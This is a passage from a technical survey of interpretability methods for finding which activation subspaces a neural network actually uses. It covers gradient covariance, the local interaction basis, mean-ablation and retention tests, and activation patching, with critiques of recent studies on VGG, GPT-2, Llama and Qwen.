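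The count is more relevant to nonlinear compression. Zheng and colleagues showed that the number of active units in an ideal variational autoencoder equals the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. However, this dimension may be too small a code size for a set that closes on itself. A continuous encoder needs two coordinates for a circle, because any continuous map from the circle to a line gives some different points the same code.

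Distances between codes also contain no information about the layers that follow. In the four-coordinate network, a dense enough sample would give a dimension of three, counting z₁, z₂ and z₃, even though z₁ has no effect on the output. A sparser sample would give a lower number, mostly because z₁ has a large variance.

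## Which directions the rest of the network responds to

Spectra and nearest-neighbour estimates use only the codes, so they cannot exclude a coordinate like z₁ that the later layers don't use. Sensitivity analysis can, by changing a code slightly, running the remaining layers and measuring how much the output changes. Used alone, however, it also counts directions along which the codes never vary.

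### From one coordinate to every direction

The simplest sensitivity test changes one coordinate at a time. It adds a small number h to coordinate j of a code, runs the rest of the network on the old and new codes, and divides the change in the output by h. The result approximates column j of the Jacobian J. The squared length of this column, averaged over the data, is the sensitivity score for coordinate j. In practice, researchers get the exact derivatives from backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training.

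Scoring each coordinate separately can miss the effect of combining them. *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the function x₁ − x₂ − 1 as an example. Both coordinates have a score of 1, but raising them by the same amount doesn't change the output, so the function responds to only one direction.

The gradient covariance G = E[JᵀJ] measures how sensitive the output is in any direction. For a unit vector v, vᵀGv is the average squared change in the output after a small step along v, divided by the squared length of the step. The output is most sensitive along the eigenvectors of G with the largest eigenvalues, which span the active subspace. In the example, G has an eigenvalue of 2 along (1, −1) and 0 along (1, 1).

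Cui and colleagues use the same function to contrast active subspaces with principal components. For points spread evenly over a unit square, they give (1, 1) as the first principal component, which is the direction that has no effect on the function. They get this result only because they did not centre the points. After centring, the coordinates have equal variance and no correlation, so the variance is the same in every direction. The contrast still holds because principal components do not depend on the function.

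### Counting active neurons in an image classifier

Active subspaces come from uncertainty quantification, the study of how uncertain inputs affect the results of a simulation. Cui and colleagues applied them to the hidden layers of image classifiers in four steps:

1. Run an image through the network up to the chosen layer and record the code.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, the penalty that training minimises, with respect to that code.
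3. Repeat for many images, put the gradients in the columns of a matrix, and find its singular vectors and singular values. The squared singular values, divided by the number of images, are the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the gradient covariance.
4. Keep the smallest number of directions k for which (λ₁ + … + λ_k) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) is at least 1 − ε, with ε = 0.05.

For a layer of 16,384 neurons, the full gradient covariance would have 268 million entries. Cui and colleagues instead kept a running summary with far fewer columns. At each step they subtracted the smallest squared singular value from all the others, which emptied the last column, and stored the next image's gradient in it.

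One study used VGG-19, a classifier with 19 layers of weights, which originally had an accuracy of 93.28% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The study counted the directions it kept as "active neurons", although each direction mixes many neurons. To test these directions, it replaced everything after a chosen layer with a projection onto 50 directions, followed by a quadratic function of the 50 results, and then retrained the whole network.

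| Layer | Neurons | Active neurons | Accuracy after replacement | Reduction in storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8,192 | 105 | not given | not given |
| 5 | 16,384 | 84 | 91.46% | 14.4 times |
| 6 | 16,384 | 54 | 93.01% | 10.1 times |
| 7 | 16,384 | 36 | 93.38% | 7.8 times |

Retraining could have compensated for a poor choice of directions, so accuracy before retraining is more informative. It was 4.4 percentage points below the original with the cut at layer 5 and 0.6 points below with the cut at layer 7. Fifty directions at layer 7 therefore hold nearly all the information needed to identify the class. Because the quadratic function had replaced VGG-19's later layers, the experiment does not establish that those layers could classify accurately using only the 50 directions.

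The counts also depend on whether the rule uses square roots. Cui and colleagues' formula for the running summary takes the square root of both sums before dividing, so ε = 0.05 requires only 0.95², or about 90%, of the total. Their counts seem to follow this formula. At layer 7, the first 50 directions leave out 6% of the total, so requiring 95% would take more than 50 directions, but the reported count is 36.

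Using the gradient of the loss instead of the Jacobian of the ten outputs also changes how much each image counts. For the standard classification loss, the gradient with respect to the outputs is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, which are 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With two classes, its squared length is 0.0002 for an image that the network classifies correctly with 99% confidence, but 0.5 for one where it gives both classes equal probability. If the two images had similar Jacobians, the second would count about 2,500 times as much. The active subspace therefore mostly reflects images that the network classifies wrongly or with low confidence.

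The method worked less well on ResNet-110, a network in which each block adds its output to its input. The best reduced network reached 90.48% on CIFAR-10, against 93.78% for the original. The eigenvalues fell more slowly than in VGG-19, so 50 directions left out more of their total. Cui and colleagues suggest that this is because the addition makes each block's Jacobian the identity matrix plus a correction, and such a matrix is unlikely to have low rank. Transformers also add each block's output to its input, so the reduction from thousands of neurons to dozens may not carry over to them.

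### Combining sensitivity with variance

G alone is not enough to identify the directions used on task data. In the four-coordinate network, G is diag(0, 9, 100, 25), so the dormant z₄ ranks above z₂. Together z₃ and z₄ account for 93% of the trace, so the looser of the two rules above would keep them and discard z₂, even though z₂ is the source of most of the output variance. The strict 5% rule would keep z₂, z₃ and z₄.

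Cui and colleagues prove an error bound for the active subspace. The best function of the kept directions approximates the rest of the network with a mean squared error of at most a constant times the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. The constant depends on how the codes are distributed, so the spread of the codes affects the bound but not the ranking of directions.

Ranking directions by the product ΣG takes their spread into account. In the four-coordinate network, ΣG is diag(0, 9, 4, 0), so z₂ and z₃ are the two used directions. Its trace, 9 + 4 = 13, equals the total output variance. This equality holds for every linear network. For a nonlinear network with Gaussian codes, the trace is an upper bound on the output variance.

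When coordinates vary together, the whole matrix ΣG is necessary. Suppose two coordinates always have the same value, with variance 1, and the output is their difference. Multiplying each coordinate's variance by its squared slope gives 1 and 1, as though the network used both. But the output is always zero, and so is ΣG, because the codes vary only along (1, 1) and the output responds only to changes along (1, −1).

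Engineers use the same product to simplify simulations. *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation* (2022) adapts a standard technique for linear systems, using the covariances of the system's states and gradients. It chooses coordinates in which the two matrices are equal, so that each direction's variance matches its sensitivity, and then discards the directions where these values are smallest. In the four-coordinate network, multiplying z₂ by √3 makes both its variance and its squared slope 3. Rescaling z₃ similarly makes both of its values 2. These values are the square roots of 9 and 4, the corresponding eigenvalues of ΣG, which stay the same under any such change of coordinates.

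We can also compute the nonzero eigenvalues of the estimated ΣG without building either d × d matrix. If the columns of X are sampled codes minus their mean, and the columns of Y are sampled gradients, these eigenvalues are the nonzero squared singular values of YᵀX divided by the product of the two sample sizes. With 1,000 codes and 1,000 gradients, YᵀX has a million entries regardless of the layer's width.

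ΣG also has a weakness, because it averages spread and sensitivity separately. Suppose the output is the product of two coordinates, a and b. On half of the inputs, a is 1 or −1 equally often and b is 0. On the other half, a is 0 and b is 1. The output is always zero, yet ΣG = diag(¼, ⅛), because a varies only on the first half and the output is sensitive to a only on the second. In their work on degenerate parameters, Bushnaq and colleagues explicitly assume that the two averages can be taken independently, so that they can approximate the curvature of the loss by a product of an activation matrix and a Jacobian matrix.

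### Relevance to a particular answer

Principal relevant component analysis multiplies code and response separately for each input. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues introduced it in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022). Each input has a code a and a second vector c, which describes how the score for one class responds to each coordinate. The gradient can serve as c, but Chormai and colleagues mostly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score among the neurons of each layer, working backwards from the output. For a subspace whose perpendicular unit directions are the columns of U, the relevance is

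R = (Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc)

Relevance is large and positive when the code a and the response c point the same way within the subspace. The subspace with the highest average relevance is spanned by the leading eigenvectors of E[acᵀ + caᵀ]. If c equals a, these eigenvectors are the principal components of the uncentred codes.

Relevance can be negative, unlike variance and squared slope, so the method discards directions that lower the score for the class. Relevance also measures average support for the class rather than variation. If the codes of the four-coordinate network have mean zero and c is the gradient of any one output, every direction has an average relevance of zero, because its positive and negative contributions cancel. If the mean of z₂ were 2, the average relevance of z₂ to the output 3z₂ would be 6, even if z₂ never varied. The method is suited to explaining why a network assigns images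 to one class, but its eigenvalues do not indicate the number of used directions in the same sense as those of ΣG.

Chormai and colleagues tested single directions on 50 classes from ImageNet and seven from Places365, a set of scene photographs. For each class, they used one direction to rank the patches of an image by relevance. They then removed the patches, most relevant first, and recorded how quickly the class score fell. A smaller area under the curve of class scores means a better ranking. With one version of the classifier VGG16, the area was 5.36 for the relevant direction, 7.92 for the first principal component and 9.28 for a random direction. The relevant direction had the smallest area of the one-dimensional methods in all six combinations of model and explanation technique. On Places365, the difference between the relevant direction (3.80) and the principal component (3.89) was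 well within the margin of error.

The full set of activations scored 5.97 in the same VGG16 test, slightly worse than the single direction. The direction only determined the order in which patches were removed, and the complete network produced the scores, so the result does not mean that the network recognises the class from one dimension.

### The local interaction basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) combines variance and sensitivity to find new coordinates for every layer. The method works backwards from the output, applying two steps to each layer.

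- Centre the codes, find their principal components, drop those with almost no variance and rescale the others to variance 1.
- Compute how the next layer's new coordinates respond to the rescaled ones, average JᵀJ over the data, and find the eigenvectors. Drop those with almost no effect and scale the others by the square roots of their eigenvalues.

In the four-coordinate network, the first step removes z₄ because it never varies. After rescaling, z₂ has a slope of 3, and z₃ has a slope of 2 because its standard deviation was 0.2 before rescaling. The second step removes z₁ and leaves eigenvalues of 9 and 4. These are also the nonzero eigenvalues of ΣG. In general, the two-step method gives the same nonzero eigenvalues as ΣG if G measures the response of the next layer's new coordinates. A variant that measured the response of the final layer gave similar results.

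The method excluded irrelevant directions better than principal components did in a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. Bushnaq and colleagues inspected the first 25 directions in a middle layer across five trained copies. They found 14 principal components that seemed to have no effect on later layers, but only three such directions in the new basis. However, the new directions were not consistently easier to interpret.

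The new basis had a clearer advantage in small networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 60 neurons in each of two hidden layers. Bushnaq and colleagues removed connections between directions in neighbouring layers, starting with the weakest, until accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. The new basis needed fewer connections than principal components at every layer in all five networks. It also captured the distinction between animals and vehicles in a single direction, while principal components spread it over several. At the final layer, this direction alone separated the two groups with a score of 0.932 out of a perfect 1, compared with 0.946 for the whole network. Setting the value along this direction to its average for the correct group raised ten-class accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that later layers use it.

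On GPT-2 small, the basis offered little improvement. With either basis, 80–95% of the connections could be removed before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis allowed slightly more to be removed in some layers. The first four directions followed a token's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning, and principal components gave similar results. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect superposition is the reason. If so, no set of perpendicular directions could separate the features, even if it correctly identified the subspace the model uses.

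Jacobians also take a lot of computation. The principal components for GPT-2 small came from 51 million tokens, but the Jacobians came from only 512,000 and still took about 24 hours of processor time on a high-end graphics card. Each position in a text can affect later ones, so an exact calculation would need slopes for every pair of positions. To reduce the work, the researchers combined positions with random signs and computed the slopes of the combination.

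### The rank of a product of Jacobians

Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the effect of a small change at the first layer on the last. In May 2026, Fernando and Guitchounts reported this product for three language models in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. For the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B,

P = J₃₁J₃₀ … J₀

is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Its effective rank was 6.7, using shares p_k = σ_k² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …), where the σ are its singular values. The figure was 5.9 for Gemma 4 E4B, which has 2,560 dimensions, and about 42 for OLMo 3 7B. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the bottleneck "bounds from above" the number of independent features that a forward pass can carry from the embedding to the output.

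This is hard to apply to a real forward pass because of how they computed the Jacobians. They ran 1,000 samples of encyclopedia text, recorded the last token's vector at each layer, and passed each vector through a copy of the layer as if it were the only token in the text. A single token always gets all of the attention weight, so the Jacobians omit what arrives from earlier tokens and any effect that changing the vector has on where the model attends.

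The product also seems to use each layer's average Jacobian over the 1,000 samples. A follow-up experiment that definitely used these averages gave an effective rank of 7.1, close to the original figure. Averaging can raise or lower the rank, so the rank of a product of averages does not limit the rank of the Jacobian for any single forward pass. For example, if half of the inputs have the Jacobian diag(1, 0) and half have diag(0, 1), each has rank 1, but their average has rank 2. If the two halves instead have diag(1, 1) and diag(1, −1), each has rank 2, but their average has rank 1.

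Even an exact Jacobian from one text would not support the claim, because effective rank does not limit how much information a map preserves. For example, a map that multiplies one direction by 140 and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged also has an effective rank of 6.7 by the same formula. That map is invertible, so the whole input can be recovered from the output. If the shares were computed from the singular values instead of their squares, its effective rank would be about 3,600.

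A product can also have a low effective rank when none of its factors does. If each of 32 layers stretched the same direction by 17% and left the others unchanged, the product would stretch that direction about 150-fold. This would bring the product's effective rank below 7, even though each layer's effective rank would be almost 4,096. So the residual connections that may have kept the rank high in ResNet-110 do not prevent a low effective rank over many layers.

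The product also ends at the final residual stream, before the normalisation and the matrix that produce the predictions. Normalisation removes most of the effect of changing a vector's length, so a large response at this point may have little effect on the output.

The measurements are better evidence that training concentrates amplification in a few directions. In OLMo, the effective rank of the product fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterwards. The real drop may be larger, because Fernando and Guitchounts kept at most 512 singular values while multiplying, which limits the effective rank to 512. In Llama, they also kept the eigenvalues of each average Jacobian but replaced the part that the eigenvalues don't determine with random numbers of the same overall size. This raised the effective rank from 7.1 to 216, so the concentration depends on learned structure, not just on the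 sizes of the entries. A small random change to an early vector would therefore probably affect the last layer mainly along a few directions, at least in this simplified version of the model.

### Saturation and the size of the change

A Jacobian describes the response to a very small change, but codes often differ by large amounts. If the output is tanh(10z) and z is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the output is almost exactly 1 or −1 and is nearly flat around both codes. The variance of z is 1, but the mean squared slope is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, so ΣG is practically zero even though z completely determines the output. This effect, called saturation, can cause any method that uses only local slopes to miss a direction the network needs. The upper limit on output variance does not apply here because these codes are not Gaussian.

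The opposite error occurs when the output has a steep slope but varies little. Suppose z is Gaussian with variance 1 and the output is 0.01 sin(1000z). The mean squared slope is 50, but the output variance is 0.00005, so ΣG overstates the variance by a factor of a million.

Larger steps reduce both errors. One option is to change the code by an amount typical of the data, such as one standard deviation along the direction, and to measure the actual change in the output. Another is integrated gradients, which Bushnaq and colleagues used to measure the connections between directions, though not to choose the directions themselves. For coordinate j of a code z,

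A_j = z_j ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂z_j (αz) dα

The integral averages the slope along a straight line from zero to the code. For a function of one coordinate, A is exactly f(z) − f(0). It is therefore 1 or −1 in the saturated example, and its mean square is 0.00005 in the steep one. In both examples, the mean square of A matches the output variance. With several coordinates, the contributions add up to f(z) − f(0). However, the line can pass through codes that never occur, such as z = 0 in the saturated example, and a different starting point can give different contributions.

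The direction a network responds to most strongly may depend on the size of the change. Cui and colleagues looked for a single change to the pixels that would make VGG-19 misclassify as many CIFAR-10 images as possible. The leading eigenvector of the gradient covariance is the best choice for a very small change, but the loss is nonlinear, so they recomputed the eigenvector after each step. The final change altered the predicted class of 75% of test images, compared with 17% for a random change of the same length. This strong response is not evidence that the network uses the direction on its task, because real images may not vary along it.

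Counts of parameters depend on scale in the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a single weight w with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is very small. Their effective parameter count is 1 if the tolerated increase in loss is tiny, because the first term dominates, and falls to ½ for larger increases, where the second term dominates. Similarly, a count of sensitive directions is incomplete without the size of the change tested. Replacing a component of the code with its mean tests a change of the size that the task data produce.

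## Running the network with a subspace kept or removed

To test a subspace on the task itself, researchers replace part of each code with its mean while the network runs, then measure performance. A retention test keeps the chosen subspace and replaces everything outside it. An ablation test replaces the subspace and keeps the rest. If the columns of a d × k matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and μ is the mean code, the tests change each code z as follows:

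retention: z → μ + UUᵀ(z − μ)

ablation: z → μ + (I − UUᵀ)(z − μ)

The later layers then run as usual. Retention tests whether the subspace is sufficient for the task, and ablation tests whether it is needed.

In the four-coordinate network, keeping only z₁ preserves 99% of the variance but makes every output constant. Keeping only z₂ and z₃ leaves every output unchanged. Unlike gradients, this method still works when the output saturates. In the earlier example with output tanh(10z), replacing z with its mean of 0 changes the output by almost exactly 1.

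A subspace can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. If a layer holds two copies of a variable and later layers can use either, the network can do the task with only one of them, and it can still do the task if that copy alone is removed.

### The value that replaces the removed part

Some researchers replace the removed part with zero instead of its mean. *H-Probes* (2026), for example, does this to test a subspace that encodes tree structure in a language model. Using zero also removes the constant part of a code. If z₄ always equalled 100 in the four-coordinate network, replacing it with its mean would change nothing, but replacing it with zero would change the third output by 500.

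The mean is not always the gentler choice. Salfati tried both on the feed-forward part of the last block of Mistral 7B, a language model. Skipping that part raised the model's perplexity by 3.05, while replacing its output with the average output raised it by 4.51. (For a language model, perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 47 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 47 tokens.)

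Results also depend on which codes go into the mean. Delisle and Tan replaced the first principal component of the residual stream either with its overall mean or with its mean at the same position in the text. The table gives the resulting loss in nats per token.

| Model | Unedited | Overall mean | Mean at the same position | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 | 3.938 |
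| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 | 2.599 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 | 2.585 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, the component seems essential when it is replaced with its overall mean, but useless when it is replaced with its mean at each position. This is probably because its massive values occur at the first position of every text, so the position mean restores them while the overall mean erases them. These models therefore need the component to differ between positions, but hardly need it to vary between texts. In Qwen, massive values also occur at later positions, which probably vary between texts, so the position mean does not fully restore them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also computes a separate mean for each position.

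### Layers, data and controls

Editing the residual stream at every position of one layer affects every path from the input to the output, unlike editing one attention output.

Editing several layers at once is a harder test than editing each one separately, because after the first edit, the later layers receive codes that differ from those used to estimate their subspaces. Salfati observed this problem when replacing whole blocks with linear approximations. Replacing only the last block of Mistral 7B raised perplexity by 1.71. When Salfati replaced five blocks in sequence, the share of variance that the approximations explained fell from 94% to 60%, and perplexity rose by 151.

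The test data should also be separate from the data used to find the subspace. After centring, 500 codes span at most 499 dimensions, so a retention test that keeps those dimensions always succeeds on the same codes.

Ablation tests need a control because removing many directions damages a network whichever ones they are. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) removed 100 random directions from 128-dimensional layers in small networks trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, and the networks lost 31–64% of their accuracy above chance. A drop after removing 100 chosen directions is therefore meaningful only if it is clearly larger than the drop from removing 100 random ones.

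A random subspace with the same rank as the chosen one may contain much less variance. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) instead sets the random subspace's dimension so that both subspaces contain the same share of the variance. *H-Probes* compares its subspace both with a random one and with the same number of leading principal components.

A random subspace is too weak a control for retention tests. If it has k of the latent space's d dimensions, it keeps a fraction k/d of the variance on average, which is 0.05% for two directions out of 4,096, so it will nearly always fail. The leading principal components or a subspace learned for a different task are better controls.

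### Keeping the directions with the most variance

To compress a network, engineers often keep its leading principal components. In April 2026, Salfati tested this on GPT-2 by projecting the residual stream in blocks 3–8 onto those components.

| Components kept, of 768 | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

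With 95% of the variance kept, the model lost most of its ability to predict text. Even with 99.9% of the variance and a third of the dimensions kept, its perplexity was three times the normal value.

Salfati's experiment was small, with components estimated from 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text and perplexity measured on 16 held-out samples. Salfati also works for a company, fraQtl AI Research, and in a companion study favours storing numbers less precisely over reducing their dimension. The percentages of variance are misleading because massive activations at the first position dominate GPT-2's spectrum, so eight components can hold 95% of the total variance while missing most of the variation among ordinary tokens. The result is therefore good evidence against choosing a subspace by its share of the raw variance, but it does not rule out a better subspace of the same size.

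Wang and colleagues' loss curve for Llama-3.1-8B implied that the residual stream needs nearly all its dimensions on general text. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) replaced single feed-forward blocks with fitted linear maps. The share of variance a map explained was a poor guide to how much it raised perplexity. A map that explained 96% of the variance in the first block's output raised perplexity by 76 in a Llama model, while one that explained only 79% raised it by 2.6 in GPT-2.

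Geometric comparisons are weaker evidence. Salfati found that the 128 leading components of a middle block in Mistral overlapped by 4% with the 128 directions that best predicted the final block's output. Two random subspaces of that size in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3% on a common measure, so variance seems almost unrelated to predictive value here. Guda found angles of 84° and 86° between the direction of the predicted token and the main axes of variance, but most pairs of directions in such large spaces are nearly perpendicular.

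### Correcting for codes that leave the subspace

A compressed network does not have to discard what lies outside the subspace for every token. Thomas (2026), in *Gated Subspace Inference for Transformer Acceleration*, splits each code x into a part inside the subspace and a remainder r. If the columns of V span the subspace, the output of a weight matrix W is exactly

Wx = (WV)(Vᵀx) + Wr

The computer stores the small matrix WV in advance. For each token, it checks whether ‖r‖/‖x‖, the length of the remainder relative to the code, is below a threshold ε. If it is, the computer skips Wr and reads only WV from memory. Otherwise it uses all of W. The error from skipping is at most ε‖x‖ times the largest factor by which W stretches any vector.

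On GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 4,096 dimensions, Thomas first tested the subspace without this correction. Keeping 64 directions multiplied perplexity by 564, keeping 128 multiplied it by 1.52, and keeping 256 left it essentially normal. With the correction at ε = 0.1, perplexity with 128 directions was only 1.002 times normal, but 36% of the token computations needed the full matrix. With 256 directions, almost none did, so the correction made little difference.

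The test in which 256 directions succeeded was much easier than the GPT-2 test, so the two results need not conflict. Thomas used a single text of 512 tokens for all experiments, so the codes could span at most 512 directions, and 256 was half of that. The method also projected only the inputs to the weight matrices, after normalisation, and left the residual stream intact. The reported ratios are not fully comparable, because those for 64 and 128 directions imply a normal perplexity of 9.3, while the one for 256 implies 1.7. The failure with 64 directions is more informative, because the subspace was insufficient even for the text from which Thomas computed it. The reported speedup of up to 16 times is a calculation from the amount of memory read, not a measured running time.

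The threshold also applies only to the length of the remainder, not to its effect on the output. In the four-coordinate network, suppose the subspace contains z₁ and z₂ and the code is (10, 0, 0.2, 0). The remainder is 2% of the code's length, so the computer would skip it at ε = 0.05, and the second output would be 0 instead of 2. Short remainders may also have had a large effect in OPT, another language model. With 64 directions and ε = 0.05, only a quarter of its token computations skipped the remainder, but perplexity rose to almost four times its normal value.

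### Searching for the smallest sufficient subspace

One can also search directly for directions that preserve performance on the task, regardless of their variance. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) call the resulting subspace a minimal viable subspace in *Logical subspace in LLMs*. They searched for one that supports simple logic in two language models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B.

Each prompt contained a rule, a fact and a conclusion, such as "If the desk is cool, then it is pink", "The desk is pink" and "The desk is cool". The model had to answer 1 if the conclusion followed and 2 if it did not, so the correct answer here is 2. The full set had 10,720 items and covered 14 ways of phrasing the rule.

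For a given layer and rank k, the search minimises

L(U) = E[KL(p(· | x) ‖ p_U(· | x))]

Here p is the unmodified model's distribution over the next token after prompt x, and p_U is the distribution when the retention formula is applied at every token position. The objective doesn't use correct answers, so it favors a subspace that reproduces the model's own predictions, including the wrong ones.

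Kean and Boix-Adsera optimised an unconstrained d × k matrix V for 1,600 steps, with 16 prompts per step. At each step, they used QR decomposition to convert V to a matrix U with perpendicular unit columns. They started V within the 2,048 leading principal components, because a fully random start usually stalled. They computed the mean μ from neutral text that contained none of the tasks, so retention also removes anything that all the logic prompts share, unless it lies in the subspace.

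They repeated the search for several ranks at 15 depths in each model and scored each subspace on held-out items by

recovery = (accuracy with the subspace − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

The smallest rank at which the search reaches a chosen recovery is an upper bound on the true minimum, because the search can miss a solution of lower rank. It missed solutions in Qwen at layers 6–14, where a single coordinate held nearly all the variance. The objective there stayed near ln 2, the value for a model that guesses evenly between two answers when the original is certain. At layer 6, forcing the subspace to include two high-variance coordinates, which counted towards its rank, reduced the objective from 0.67 to 0.0034.

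The rank needed for logic fell with depth. At layer 22 of Qwen, 2 of 4,096 dimensions were enough, and at layer 21 of Gemma, 1 of 3,840 was enough. The three test sets had new content, new phrasings and made-up words. Averaged over the two models, accuracy on them was 0.97–0.99 normally, 0.96–0.99 with only the subspace kept, and 0.50–0.51 with the subspace removed. Removing the subspace hardly affected factual knowledge, word recall, arithmetic or a test of cognitive control, but keeping only the subspace reduced performance on them to chance or below.

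### The reasoning or the verdict

Kean and Boix-Adsera conclude that the models have a localised core machinery for logic. A more modest reading is that the subspace carries an answer, "valid" or "invalid", that earlier layers have already computed.

Several results support the modest reading. The objective compares predictions only at the end of the prompt, where the model chooses between two answers. A single number can specify that choice, so one direction can be enough once the model has computed the verdict. Simple classifiers could predict validity from the codes almost perfectly by layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma, close to the layers where the tiny subspaces appeared. Earlier layers, where the model presumably does more of the reasoning, needed higher ranks.

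The researchers also tested whether the subspace only controls whether the model prints 1 or 2. They gave the models factual questions with two options, labelled either 1 and 2 or A and B. At the last layer they tested in Qwen, removing the subspace reduced accuracy to 0% with the labels 1 and 2 but had no effect with A and B, so the subspace there does control which digit the model prints. At layer 22, removing the subspace barely reduced accuracy on factual questions labelled 1 and 2, so the subspace there does not control the printing of those digits in general.

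These controls do not rule out the possibility that the subspace carries a verdict specific to logic, because removing such a verdict would also harm only the logic task and keeping it would preserve only that task. Running the same search on another task with two answers could separate the two readings. If factual questions also need only one or two dimensions at some depth, the small rank reflects the number of possible answers more than anything about logic. There is already a hint of this in Qwen, where a rank-2 subspace learned for logic was also sufficient for telling sentences from nonsense by layer 26 and for word recall by layer 30.

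In Gemma, a rank-2 subspace grouped the codes by the form of the argument, so it held information beyond the verdict. Keeping the subspace and removing it both affected results on a separate test of multi-step deduction. The later layers may therefore use some of the same information for other kinds of inference, but the evidence that one or two dimensions contain a complete reasoning mechanism is weak.

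### How the task sets the number of dimensions

Text embeddings show more clearly how the required dimension depends on the task. An embedding model turns a whole text into one code, which other programs use to classify or search texts. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, kept only the first few coordinates of these codes and measured performance on several tasks.

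For classification, mostly of reviews and comments into a few categories, 8 coordinates worked almost as well as the full 3,584 of gte-Qwen2 or the 4,096 of SFR-2. With just 2 coordinates, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3, slightly above the 75.7 that an older model scored with all 1,024 of its coordinates. Clustering needed more coordinates, but gte-Qwen2 lost only about 0.8 points with 128. In retrieval, which requires picking out a relevant document from many similar ones, it lost about 1.5 points with 512.

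Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, also reduced the number of bits per coordinate. With 0.01% of the original storage, or about 11 bits per text, gte-Qwen2 kept 99.5% of its classification score but only 5.9% of its retrieval score. It kept 52% of its retrieval score with 0.1% of the storage and 96% with 1%. All five models tested lost more than half their retrieval score at the smallest size.

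Taking random coordinates instead of the first ones made little difference, so the information needed for classification seems to be spread over many coordinates. These experiments are also more lenient than retention tests inside a network. For classification, the researchers trained a new classifier on each shortened code. In a retention test, the network's later layers process the edited code without being retrained.

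Intrinsic dimension predicted only part of this pattern. Tsukagoshi and Sasano embedded the same 10,000 encyclopedia texts with different task instructions. For gte-Qwen2, the nearest-neighbour estimate was 22 with classification instructions, 11 with clustering instructions and 32–36 with retrieval instructions. Retrieval had the highest estimate and needed the most coordinates, but clustering needed more coordinates than classification despite its lower estimate.

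### Creating an effect with a dormant direction

Retention and ablation replace part of a code with its mean. Activation patching replaces it with the value from another input. If z_b is the code for the original input and z_s the code for the other input, patching a subspace gives

z_b → z_b + UUᵀ(z_s − z_b)

If the output changes as though the network had received the second input, researchers often conclude that the subspace carries the relevant information. Makelov and colleagues found that this conclusion can be wrong when the subspace combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

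Their three-unit network has code (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃. Suppose the original input is 1, the other input is 5, and the patch is along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve the signal-carrying unit h₃. The difference between the codes is (4, 0, 4), and its projection on that direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding this projection to the original code (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 5, the same as if the whole input had been replaced. This happens because the patch transfers part of the variation in the disconnected unit h₁ to the dormant unit h₂, which the output reads.

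The same direction also passes both tests defined at the start of this section. If the mean of x is zero, keeping only this direction changes (x, 0, x) to (x/2, x/2, 0), which still gives the output x. Removing it leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), which gives 0. A learned subspace can therefore seem both sufficient and necessary even though the unedited network carries its signal elsewhere. Rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles of these directions, so the example is clear-cut only if there is a reason to prefer the original units.

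In GPT-2, the weights after a feed-forward layer map at least three quarters of its hidden space to zero. Makelov and colleagues had the model complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". They looked for a direction that encodes which name came first, and measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% means the model had no preference on average.

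| Part patched at layer 8 | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer, whole | −8% |
| Feed-forward layer, learned direction | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% |
| Residual stream, whole | 123.6% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 127.5% |

Patching the whole feed-forward layer slightly strengthened the correct answer, while patching one direction in it removed nearly half of the preference for that answer. Most of that effect vanished when the researchers left out the part of the direction that the next weights map to zero. That part has no effect by itself, so it mattered only because it activated something else. In the residual stream, most of the effect survived the same check, which is much better evidence that the direction carries the information.

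Another explanation for the feed-forward result is that the layer might contain two subspaces that both carry the information and normally cancel, so that patching only one reveals its effect. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because similar directions should then exist in every feed-forward layer between two parts of a network that exchange information.

### Effects enlarged by training

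Even the good direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, 140.7% against 123.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* explains that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole change. One part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest has a negative effect.

Suppose the second input changes the code by (1, 0) and the output's gradient is (1, 1). Patching the whole code changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between these two vectors changes it by 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole code because patching along it also moves the code along the second coordinate, which the input never changed.

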